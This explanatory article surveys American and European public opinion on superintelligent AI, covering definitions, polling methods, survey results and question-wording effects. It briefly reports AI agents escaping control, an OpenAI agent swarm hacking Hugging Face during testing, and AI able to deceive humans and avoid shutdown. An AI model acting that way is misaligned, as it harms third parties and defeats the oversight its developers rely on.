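# Public opinion and the politics of superintelligent AI: how attitudes could shape what developers, commentators and governments say and do

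## Superintelligence, the people who speak about it, and the question of public influence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No one has built such a system, but several large technology companies say they intend to, and politicians have begun to argue over whether to help, restrain or forbid them. Most people polled, chiefly in the United States, are wary of the idea. In a democracy, one might expect such widespread wariness to influence what company heads, commentators and politicians say and do. It is hard to tell whether it does, partly because the people who might be following public opinion are also shaping it.

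### What the word covers

The usual definition of superintelligence goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a book on the subject in 2014. *Hyper intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, gives the common version, in which a system is superintelligent if it greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every living player is still far from superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. The chatbots and software agents of 2026 are far broader, and in some fields they outdo specialists, but their makers still write of superintelligence as something in the future.

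"Human-level" or "expert-level" AI is a lower bar than superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) states the difference most clearly. It is a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Respondents read a description of "Expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish or diagnosing patients as well as a specialist does. They also read a description of "Superhuman AI", which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and could design better AI systems than itself. The standard of comparison therefore rises from skilled professionals to the best human performance, and the range widens from many tasks to almost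 all. Besides defining the term, the second description included a forecast. It told respondents that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks.

Pollsters describe superintelligence in different ways. Zhang (2019) asked Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", an older research term. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of likely voters, used the phrase AI "smarter than humans". *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* deliberately left superintelligence undefined to get a baseline of what people took the word to mean. Respondents to two polls on "superintelligence" may therefore have been asked about quite different things, and this alone may explain a gap of a few points between the results.

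In September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*). The order gives his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Existing legal definitions of AI stand unchanged for now, as the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?* In December, Giella (2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*) quoted Trump's explanation of the term: "It's not artificial, it's super." Used this way, the term covers even simple AI such as a spam filter. An American who hears it from a pollster today may well think of the chatbot on their phone. Answers collected before and after the order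 can therefore be safely compared only where the questionnaire defined the term.

### Why people now treat it as near

By December 2026, AI systems write much of the software that goes into their successors and produce original mathematics. One has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, dated a sharp acceleration to "roughly this summer" and attributed it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason forecasts have shortened, because if better models speed up the making of better models, AI could go quickly from expert-level to superhuman. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, told Allen (2026), in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that models "are getting superhuman in many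 of their capabilities". Shortly before he said this, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone out of control during testing and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

These men sell AI, so their warnings that it may soon surpass humanity are also a kind of advertising. People with no model to sell take the prospect seriously too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible. He thinks learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years, and that the United States cannot gain that much time by slowing down alone.

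### Who does the talking

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. A chief executive or founder usually speaks for each company. Many of these leaders sat at one table at the White House on the day of the renaming order. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* lists Amodei, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized Trump's terms to them: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

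Voters can remove elected politicians but not the executives, who answer to boards, investors, customers and staff. Public opinion reaches the executives mostly through those people or through the threat of regulation.

Commentators, who include writers, broadcasters, researchers, religious leaders and campaigners, have no power over AI development except through persuasion. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears* reports that the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems can be built and controlled safely, and until the public strongly approved. The second condition makes public opinion part of the demand and gives campaigners a reason to commission polls.

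These roles overlap. The institute both campaigns and publishes surveys. Dean Ball, a widely read commentator on AI, served in the Trump administration and now works for OpenAI as its head of strategic futures. When someone with this background changes his position, it is hard to know which audience he is responding to.

Some polls sample all adults and others only likely voters, who tend to be older, but country matters more. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found that people in China and India were often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Great Britain. Most of the surveys it drew on come from North America and Europe, so claims about what "the public" thinks of superintelligence are nearly always about Americans.

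### From opinion to speech and back

The public and the people who speak about superintelligence could influence each other. Speakers read surveys of public attitudes, and some then change what they say or do. What they say reaches the public and may shape the attitudes that the next survey measures.

Parts of the loop are easy to see. In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies offer. Within weeks, Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, used the results to argue that most people do not want what Silicon Valley regards as utopia. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, suggests influence in the other direction, reading a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans now believe the AI leaders' own warnings that their technology could destroy humanity. That reading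 is plausible, but a single poll cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the events they warned about.

The same problem affects the middle step, from surveys to changed speech. When Amodei explained in September why he had come to favour slowing down, he gave two reasons, the acceleration of AI progress and the Hugging Face incident. He did not cite public opinion, although he did add that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology. His position moved towards what American poll respondents say they want, but it may have moved for the reasons he gave, and the same events may have been moving the respondents. Public opinion may also not reach developers at all. Teslo quotes an Anthropic researcher who agreed that people should be angry with those developing AI, then explained why their anger would not trouble him: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those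 people."

Claims about the influence of public opinion are more useful when they specify what it changed, because words are the easiest thing to change. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people everywhere should democratically decide the limits on what AI systems may do, but that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Three and a half years later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both are statements of principle that don't prevent anyone from training a model.

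Company policy can require a greater sacrifice, such as losing time in a race with rivals. On the same day as that second OpenAI post, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that the delay was mostly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour fits what its makers intend). But Anthropic can reverse the delay, and its rivals need not follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legislation to set the pace.

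Of these, only law binds every company it covers, whether or not the company agrees. Some acts are hard to classify. At the September meeting, the developers signed an accord promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. It is voluntary, so for now it counts as company policy, but Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering making it binding. The renaming order is a government act in form, but so far it has mainly changed vocabulary.

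### How to read a survey

A survey questions a sample, a small group standing in for a population, and how well it represents that population depends largely on how people were recruited. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A probability panel is a standing group recruited in that way, usually by post to randomly drawn addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. Opt-in samples are quick and cheap, and they dominate the field. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the AI opinion studies they could classify used probability samples, while 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustment. AP-NORC, which published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), ordinarily polls from a probability panel. The AI Policy Institute bought its respondents from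 opt-in web panels. Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through a panel and described all of them as randomly selected, but readers can conclude little from that without knowing how the panel recruited its members.

Pollsters correct a lopsided sample by weighting. If too few young men answer, each young man's answer counts for more. The AI Policy Institute weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that the pollster did not measure. People who take web surveys for pocket money may be more at ease with computers than other people of the same age and schooling, which could affect their answers about AI.

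The margin of error measures how far a poll result might differ from the true figure because of random sampling. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the margin at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents split evenly, that is 3.1 percentage points, so a reported 50% is compatible with anything from about 47% to 53%. Weighting widens the margin, because a sample in which some answers count more than others behaves like a smaller one. That is probably why the AI Policy Institute gave ±4.2 points for its 1,007 likely voters, the margin expected from about 540 people chosen purely at random. Bryson Gillette's ±2.2 points for 2,000 adults matches the formula with no allowance for weighting, so the two published margins are not directly comparable. Subgroups have larger margins because they contain fewer people. The institute's figures for Republicans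 rest on about 339 people, for whom the formula gives more than five points even before any allowance for weighting.

The formula assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel lacks, and does not account for badly worded questions. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute checked its panel by commissioning the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were close. This is mildly reassuring, but YouGov's American panel is also opt-in, so the two panels could share a bias.

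Question format matters as much as sampling. A forced-choice question asks respondents to pick between two stated policies, such as mandatory safety standards and no regulation, usually with a "not sure" option. This prevents them from agreeing with every statement that sounds good. But the answers only rank the options offered, so a policy can look popular because the alternative is unpopular. In the institute's survey, a temporary ban on more powerful AI easily beat no regulation but lost heavily to mandatory standards.

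Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, as distinct from the opinions they give when asked. Just before the November midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That result measures opinion, but not whether any of these voters would abandon a candidate over the issue, a distinction politicians understand. The AI Policy Institute's finding that 74% of likely voters expect AI to become a more important political issue is closer to a measure of salience, but it records a prediction about politics in general. People who make that prediction may still base their own votes on other issues, such as grocery prices.

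## What surveys find about building machines smarter than people

In June 2018 Americans were split on whether anyone should build machines that can do most of what people do for a living. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 adults through the pollster YouGov and found 31% in support, 27% opposed, 29% neither and 12% unsure. In September 2026, 58% of American voters opposed building superintelligence. Opposition has grown, though perhaps by much less than the difference between 27% and 58%, because the two questions described different machines.

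### The early surveys

Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that beat the median person at almost every task that matters to today's economy. In their chapter *High-level machine intelligence*, they noted that many people would call this human-level AI. Respondents were more negative about its consequences than about developing it. In the long run, 34% expected it to harm humanity and 26% expected it to do good. The 34% included the 12% of respondents who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction.

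Few respondents doubted that such machines were coming, and the median respondent put the chance at 54% by 2028. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using a method from an earlier survey of AI researchers, they found that the public gave even odds of such machines by 2026. The researchers had given even odds by 2061, and the public's forecast now looks more accurate.

In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, again through YouGov, asked Americans about superintelligence by name, and 63% wanted regulation to prevent it. In January 2025 YouGov asked British adults a similar question for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. *Time* magazine reported that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Both sponsors want tighter control of AI, and sponsors help decide the questions. Both questions also presented a single policy for people to support, which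 tends to raise agreement.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that Bryson Gillette ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. On superhuman AI, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and about another third said that development should wait until someone shows it can be made safe and controllable, for a combined 64%. Another 16% were content with development under current conditions, 16% fell in between, and 5% favored full speed.

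The same respondents answered the same question about expert-level AI, and 17% said never while 40% said only once it is proven safe. The combined share giving either answer was just seven points higher for superhuman AI, but the share saying never was nearly twice as high.

Respondents had rated lists of benefits and risks before answering, so the pollster had just prompted them to think about the subject. Two-thirds called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and about as many called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to. Many people must have accepted both reasons. Despite the resistance, 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI.

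### What Americans said in 2026

The 58% figure comes from a later Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. Mousicos reports that the firm asked about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The survey also found that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. That is close to the share opposed, which suggests that loss of control is a large part of the objection, although the published figures do not show whether the same people gave both answers.

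Most other pollsters in 2026 asked about AI in general or about "powerful" AI. The most useful poll is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after weeks of news about AI agents escaping control. It gave American adults four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, had also concluded that Americans want to slow development without stopping it.

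The 30% who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll would allow development to resume after a safety evaluation, whereas the 30% in the Future of Life Institute's survey would never allow it. Quinnipiac's group is better compared with the full 64% who told Bryson Gillette "never" or "only once safe". On that comparison, support for a halt is less than half as high in Quinnipiac's poll. One likely reason is that Quinnipiac offered the option of slowing down, which many people who dislike the present pace would accept. Another is that "powerful AI systems" already exist and many people use them, whereas superhuman AI is still hypothetical.

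Polls on the pace of AI give steadier results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% of adults said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", with 16% unsure. AP-NORC put a similar question to 2,140 adults from a probability panel in late September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, the reason Trump gives for not slowing down.

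How many Americans say they fear human extinction from AI depends heavily on how the pollster asks. Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens from its opt-in panel how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In that poll, 45% were concerned. Some of the gap may reflect a real change in opinion over the summer, but Quinnipiac also asked about a weaker claim, that AI "could potentially" threaten survival rather than that it "will" end the human race. YouGov also recorded 18% as not sure, while almost everyone gave Quinnipiac an answer.

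Most people worry about other harms from AI before they worry about extinction. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers thirteen areas of life. Personal privacy rated worst, with 69% expecting a negative impact over ten years and 6% a positive one, followed by children's safety online and jobs. Medical research was the only area with more optimists than pessimists, 57% to 16%. Politicians could therefore act on public unease about AI through issues such as privacy and jobs, without mentioning superintelligence.

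Even more people distrust the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust in them at all and 29% had "not so much", for a total of 74%. Only 3% had a lot. Some opposition to companies building superintelligence may be opposition to these particular companies, and might weaken if a different body were in charge. Bryson Gillette's 2025 results fit that interpretation. When asked who should decide whether to develop advanced AI, respondents preferred scientific organisations and government regulators to technology companies.

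### What moved and what did not

The 2018 and 2026 surveys differ too much to show that opposition rose 31 points, from 27% to 58%. Zhang and Dafoe described a weaker machine in 2018 and sampled all adults, while Bryson Gillette sampled registered voters. Zhang and Dafoe also offered a neutral answer, and 41% of their respondents chose either that or "don't know". If the survey had made those people pick a side, opposition in 2018 could have been anywhere from 27% to 68%, a range that includes 58%.

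Repeated questions are a better guide to changes in opinion, though they cover a shorter period and concern AI in general. Quinnipiac has repeated several of its questions. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports one of the changes, and the March trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) contain others. For YouGov, the earlier results come from the Future of Life Institute's summary, which paraphrases the questions, so they probably match the later ones. Annenberg interviewed a probability panel twice, reaching 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July. Most took part both times.

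| Share of Americans who say that... | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | Quinnipiac University Poll | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
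| AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov | 40% (March 2025) | 46% (April 2026) |
| They are concerned about AI ending the human race | YouGov | 37% (March 2025) | 45% (April 2026) |
| They are concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies | YouGov | 74% (March 2025) | 74% (April 2026) |
| AI's impact on the United States will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% (Feb.–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
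| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65% (Feb.–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| They oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (Feb.–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

Americans became more negative about AI between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and their views then mostly held steady. The eight-point rise in fear of extinction is probably real, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than five or six points if YouGov's earlier poll was about the size of the later one. But two polls a year apart cannot show whether the rise is a lasting trend or a rebound from an unusually low month.

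The public had already soured on AI by September 2026, when the heads of AI companies made their loudest calls for a slowdown, so those calls cannot have caused the souring. They also did not visibly deepen it on Quinnipiac's measure of everyday harm, which was no higher at the end of that month than in March. They may still have raised fear of extinction, which YouGov last measured in the spring, before those calls.

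The one large shift within 2026 was in opposition to local data centres, which rose by about 12 points in four months (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 17). Views of AI's overall impact on the country did not change measurably. Many people have yet to settle on a view, so a stable total can hide a good deal of individual change. In Annenberg's panel, the correlation between a person's two answers on AI's national impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

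Demand for oversight was already high in 2018, when 82% of Americans agreed that AI or robots need careful management. In September 2026, 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. The questions differ too much to show whether demand rose, but there was little support for leaving AI alone at either date.

### Who favours it and who opposes it

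Supporters of building superhuman AI differ more from the general public than opponents do. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, two-thirds of the 16% who accepted development under current conditions were male. This group also leaned young and Republican, 22% of them worked in technology, and 42% used AI tools every day. Opponents leaned older and female but otherwise looked much like the country, as expected of a group that includes nearly two-thirds of it.

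Men have been more positive than women in every survey that asked about AI's benefits. In 2018, 39% of men and 25% of women supported developing high-level machine intelligence. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, 39% of men and 23% of women expected AI's effects on society to be positive. But men and women were about equally worried about extinction, at 45% and 46%. Support was also higher among richer people. In 2018, 47% of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported high-level machine intelligence, compared with 24% of those with incomes below $30,000.

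Democrats and Republicans differ most on questions about government or the pace of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders report that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. In Annenberg's summer wave, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap is only five points on whether AI will have a negative impact on the country (41% and 36%), and four points on fear of extinction in the YouGov poll (52% and 48%). In 2026, questions about government or pace are partly about Trump's record, so some of the gap on them may reflect views of the president more than views of the technology.

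Democrats became the warier party only recently, so the partisan pattern could change again. In 2018 they were more likely than Republicans to support developing AI, and in 2024 they were still more likely to trust it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats in 2024 had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans.

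On age the polls contradict one another. Four of them bear on the question:

- AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll from May 2025 in which 91% of baby boomers, but only 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z, wanted companies to take AI slowly.
- Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* says that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think AI was moving too fast.
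- AP-NORC found the reverse in September 2026, with more concern among people under 30 than among those of 60 or older.
- Annenberg also found the young gloomier. In its summer wave 47% of adults under 30, but only 30% of those over 64, expected AI's impact on the country to be negative.

The surveys conflict partly because they measure different attitudes. An older person can want companies to be careful without expecting much harm, while a younger person has more working years at stake. In Annenberg's survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for jobs, compared with 50% of those over 64. But this can't explain the whole conflict, because Fox News and AP-NORC both asked about speed. Fox News sampled registered voters and AP-NORC sampled all adults, and young people who register to vote may differ from those who don't.

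Young people may also have changed their minds. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI became less favourable in 2026, especially among young adults. Yet Annenberg's young respondents were already the most pessimistic age group in February and March, and YouGov's April poll showed almost no age pattern in fear of extinction. Of these surveys, only Bryson Gillette's covers age and superhuman AI together, and its opponents tend to be older. The evidence so far is too weak to say confidently that either the young or the old are the main opponents of superintelligence.

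People who use AI a lot tend to think better of it, but many still worry about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 29% a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already think well of it may use it more. Still, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. Rutgers found daily users almost as likely to be worried as Americans in general, 48% against 50%. Worry has not fallen as more people use AI, either. A Fox News poll found that monthly use among voters had risen by six points since June, to 48%, while the share extremely or very worried about AI had risen by seven points in two years.

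Knowledge of AI appears to have the opposite effect. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do. Among those with high scores, 72% wanted superhuman AI either never built or held back until safe, compared with 49% of those with low scores. The test partly produced this result, because respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Those answers are correct, but they are also reasons for alarm, so a high score partly measures worry about AI.

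Self-described experts leaned the other way, with 46% supporting unrestricted development. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported it. But the most popular option among AI workers was slow, heavily regulated development, so at least some of them must have endorsed both.

### Beyond the United States

The British figure of 60% for a ban is close to the 63% of Americans who wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence in 2023. Zhang and Dafoe compared Americans with the European public on a milder question, whether robots and AI require careful management. Eurobarometer, the EU's own opinion survey, had asked this in 2017, and 88% of people across the EU agreed. The American figure a year later was 82%, lower partly because more Americans said they did not know. Because such large majorities agreed in both places, the question is a poor measure of how the two publics differ.

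Attitudes in Europe differ between social groups in a similar way to those in the United States. In the same Eurobarometer, 67% of men in EU countries and 54% of women viewed AI positively. Among people who had trouble paying their bills most of the time, 40% viewed robots and AI negatively, compared with 27% of those who rarely or never did.

Dreksler and colleagues found greater optimism about AI in China and India, but people there may not be as optimistic about superintelligence. In 2018, Americans supported developing AI by 41% to 22%, while the same respondents were almost evenly divided on machines that could do most people's jobs.

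## How far the public is divided, and how question wording changes the answer

A public can be divided over superintelligence in at least three ways, any of which can occur without the others. About as many people may favour a policy as oppose it. Supporters of the two main parties may disagree, even where one view has a clear majority overall. Or small groups who feel strongly on opposite sides may fight over the issue while most people care little about it.

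Americans are almost evenly split between optimism and pessimism about AI. In a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people from online panels, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 44% were optimistic about its future development and 41% were pessimistic. Yet 57% also said AI was moving too fast, and only 2% said too slowly. At least 16% of the sample must therefore have thought the pace too fast without being pessimistic.

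People who want restraint on superintelligence are about evenly split over whether it should ever be allowed. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), about as many people would never allow superhuman AI as would wait for proof that it is safe. Neither group wants companies to build it now.

### Standards, a ban or no rules

The best evidence on how much the alternatives matter comes from the AI Policy Institute, which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute described three policies and made voters choose between them two at a time:

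- No regulation, under which AI developers would face no new rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal acts.
- Mandatory standards, under which developers would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. These had to address extreme risks, including AI helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.
- A ban on building anything more powerful than existing systems, lasting until research proved that such systems would be safe.

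| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Standards won both of their pairings by at least three to one. The ban won or lost by about 45 points, depending on its opponent.

The same people apparently answered all three questions. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which prints the full questionnaire, marks the questions that went to only part of the sample, and these carry no such mark. That allows a simple calculation. Some 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over standards. Even if all of the 21% were also among the 63%, at least 42 points of the ban's support, or two-thirds of it, disappeared once standards were on offer. At most 13 points can have gone to "not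 sure", so at least 29 went to standards. (The institute did split its sample for some items. If it did so here without marking it, 42 points would be an estimate of the drop and not a minimum.)

The institute reads most of the ban's support as a rejection of having no rules, and the calculation supports this. But one voter in five still preferred the ban when strict standards were also an option. The standards option described rules meant to stop AI from evading human control, and voters had no reason to doubt that such rules would work, though many AI researchers doubt it. If the public came to share that doubt, some of the 66% might move to the ban, but the June survey doesn't measure how many would.

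A parallel set of questions about local data centres produced a smaller shift. 57% of voters preferred to have no new data centres in their community when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules. That fell to 38% when the alternative came with AI guardrails, and 47% accepted the regulated data centre. The ban on data centres lost a third of its support, compared with two-thirds for the ban on more powerful AI. One likely reason is that AI rules would not reduce a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills.

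The institute also reported that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails, but the only alternative was a data centre without them. When voters could choose to have no data centre, Democrats split 44% to 44%, and Republicans favoured the regulated data centre by 54% to 29%.

### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

Democrats and Republicans barely differ on whether AI should stay under control. In the June survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Similarly, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The party subgroups are small enough that chance alone could produce gaps of seven to ten points, so these differences may not be real.

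Other pollsters have found much the same. In 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten humanity's future. The University of Maryland's surveys give people arguments from both sides before asking them to decide, and found that about eight in ten supporters of each party favoured testing AI programs before they are used.

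Partisan differences are larger when the question is about forbidding something. When an AI Policy Institute survey offered a choice between a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a 17-point gap that is too large to put down to chance. Democrats were also 15 points more likely to refuse a local data centre when the alternative was one with guardrails. Both gaps are wider than the 11 points, on export controls, that the institute reported as the widest when it called partisan differences "negligible". So the parties agree that AI needs rules, but Republicans are more reluctant to prohibit it. The survey predates September, when Trump publicly embraced superintelligence by name, and the parties may have moved apart since.

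### How strongly people feel

Americans show little sign of being split between an intensely excited minority and an intensely concerned one. The institute asked voters whether they were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about its risks. Only 5% were "mostly excited", while 34% were "mostly concerned". Even among Republicans, the strongly concerned outnumbered the strongly excited by 28% to 7%.

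Almost all the strong feeling is therefore on one side. The keenest supporters of fast development may still have plenty of influence, since many work in the industry, but they are too few to form a rival bloc of voters. However, ticking "mostly concerned" on a survey takes no effort, and many people who tick it may never act on their concern.

### Why 82% would wait but only 21% chose a ban

In the June sample, 82% of voters agreed that companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it. When the same voters could choose standards instead, only 21% chose a ban that would last until research proved more powerful systems safe. Both policies would halt development until a condition is met, so at least 61% of voters accepted the first but did not choose the second.

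Part of the explanation is that the policies differ. The ban would stop any AI more powerful than today's, whereas the statement concerned only AI smarter than humans. A voter could also see mandatory standards as a way to make companies demonstrate control, in which case agreeing with the statement and then choosing standards would be consistent.

The rest probably comes from how the institute asked. Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, out of politeness or because agreeing is easier than thinking of an objection. A pollster can measure it by showing half the sample the opposite statement. If 82% of one half agreed that companies should wait and 40% of the other half agreed that they need not, at least 22 points of agreement would be spurious. The June questionnaire has no reversed statements, but its question formats can be roughly compared.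 Agreement averaged 84% across the three agree-or-disagree statements on control. Support for oversight averaged 68% across the five questions where voters chose between two approaches, and 65% across the three that gave arguments for and against a single proposal.

These questions cover different policies, so acquiescence may not explain the whole gap of 16 to 19 points. Even if it did, well over 60% would still want companies to wait.

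The order of the questions may also have raised the 82% figure. In the published questionnaire, voters were told just before that question that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI, and were asked whether Congress should address it. People who had just agreed would find it awkward to say that companies may go ahead without showing they can control the technology.

A conditional ban, one that ends when a stated condition is met, attracts more people than a permanent one because they can support it while disagreeing about when, or whether, the condition will be met. One voter may expect proof of safety within two years while another thinks it impossible, and both can agree to wait for it. They would disagree once a developer announced that it had the proof. The June statement also did not specify who would judge that proof.

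### Other ways to move a result

People usually answer survey questions even about things they have never considered. The AI Policy Institute described an obscure federal testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and asked whether Congress should make it permanent. About 64% said yes. Few of them had probably held that view before the survey, so the figure mostly measures how people react to the description. Such reactions are real, and a campaign could produce them on a larger scale, but a different description might produce the opposite reaction.

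Whether people can say "don't know" seems to affect how many favour slowing AI down. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% were content with the pace and 19% were uncertain. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll from that year in which 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. That leaves 20% for all other answers, while the content and uncertain respondents in AIMS made up 49%. People with no strong view seem mostly to pick slower when they see a choice between slower and faster.

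Fewer people worried about extinction when pollsters wrote that AI "will" cause it than when they wrote "could", and even fewer call it "likely". In September 2026, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Three months earlier, only 27% of registered voters had called extinction likely in a poll for the magazine The Argument.

*Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57% wanted more government oversight even if it slowed progress. The mention of slower progress may explain some of that drop, though Quinnipiac also mentioned it and found 86% support for independent safety standards. Perhaps the word "government" put people off more than "slower" did. Mentioning China has a clearer effect. In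 a survey from 2024 or earlier, the Republican-aligned America's New Majority Project found that 66% preferred policies limiting rapid AI development. When the survey mentioned that China might take the lead, the share wanting AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%.

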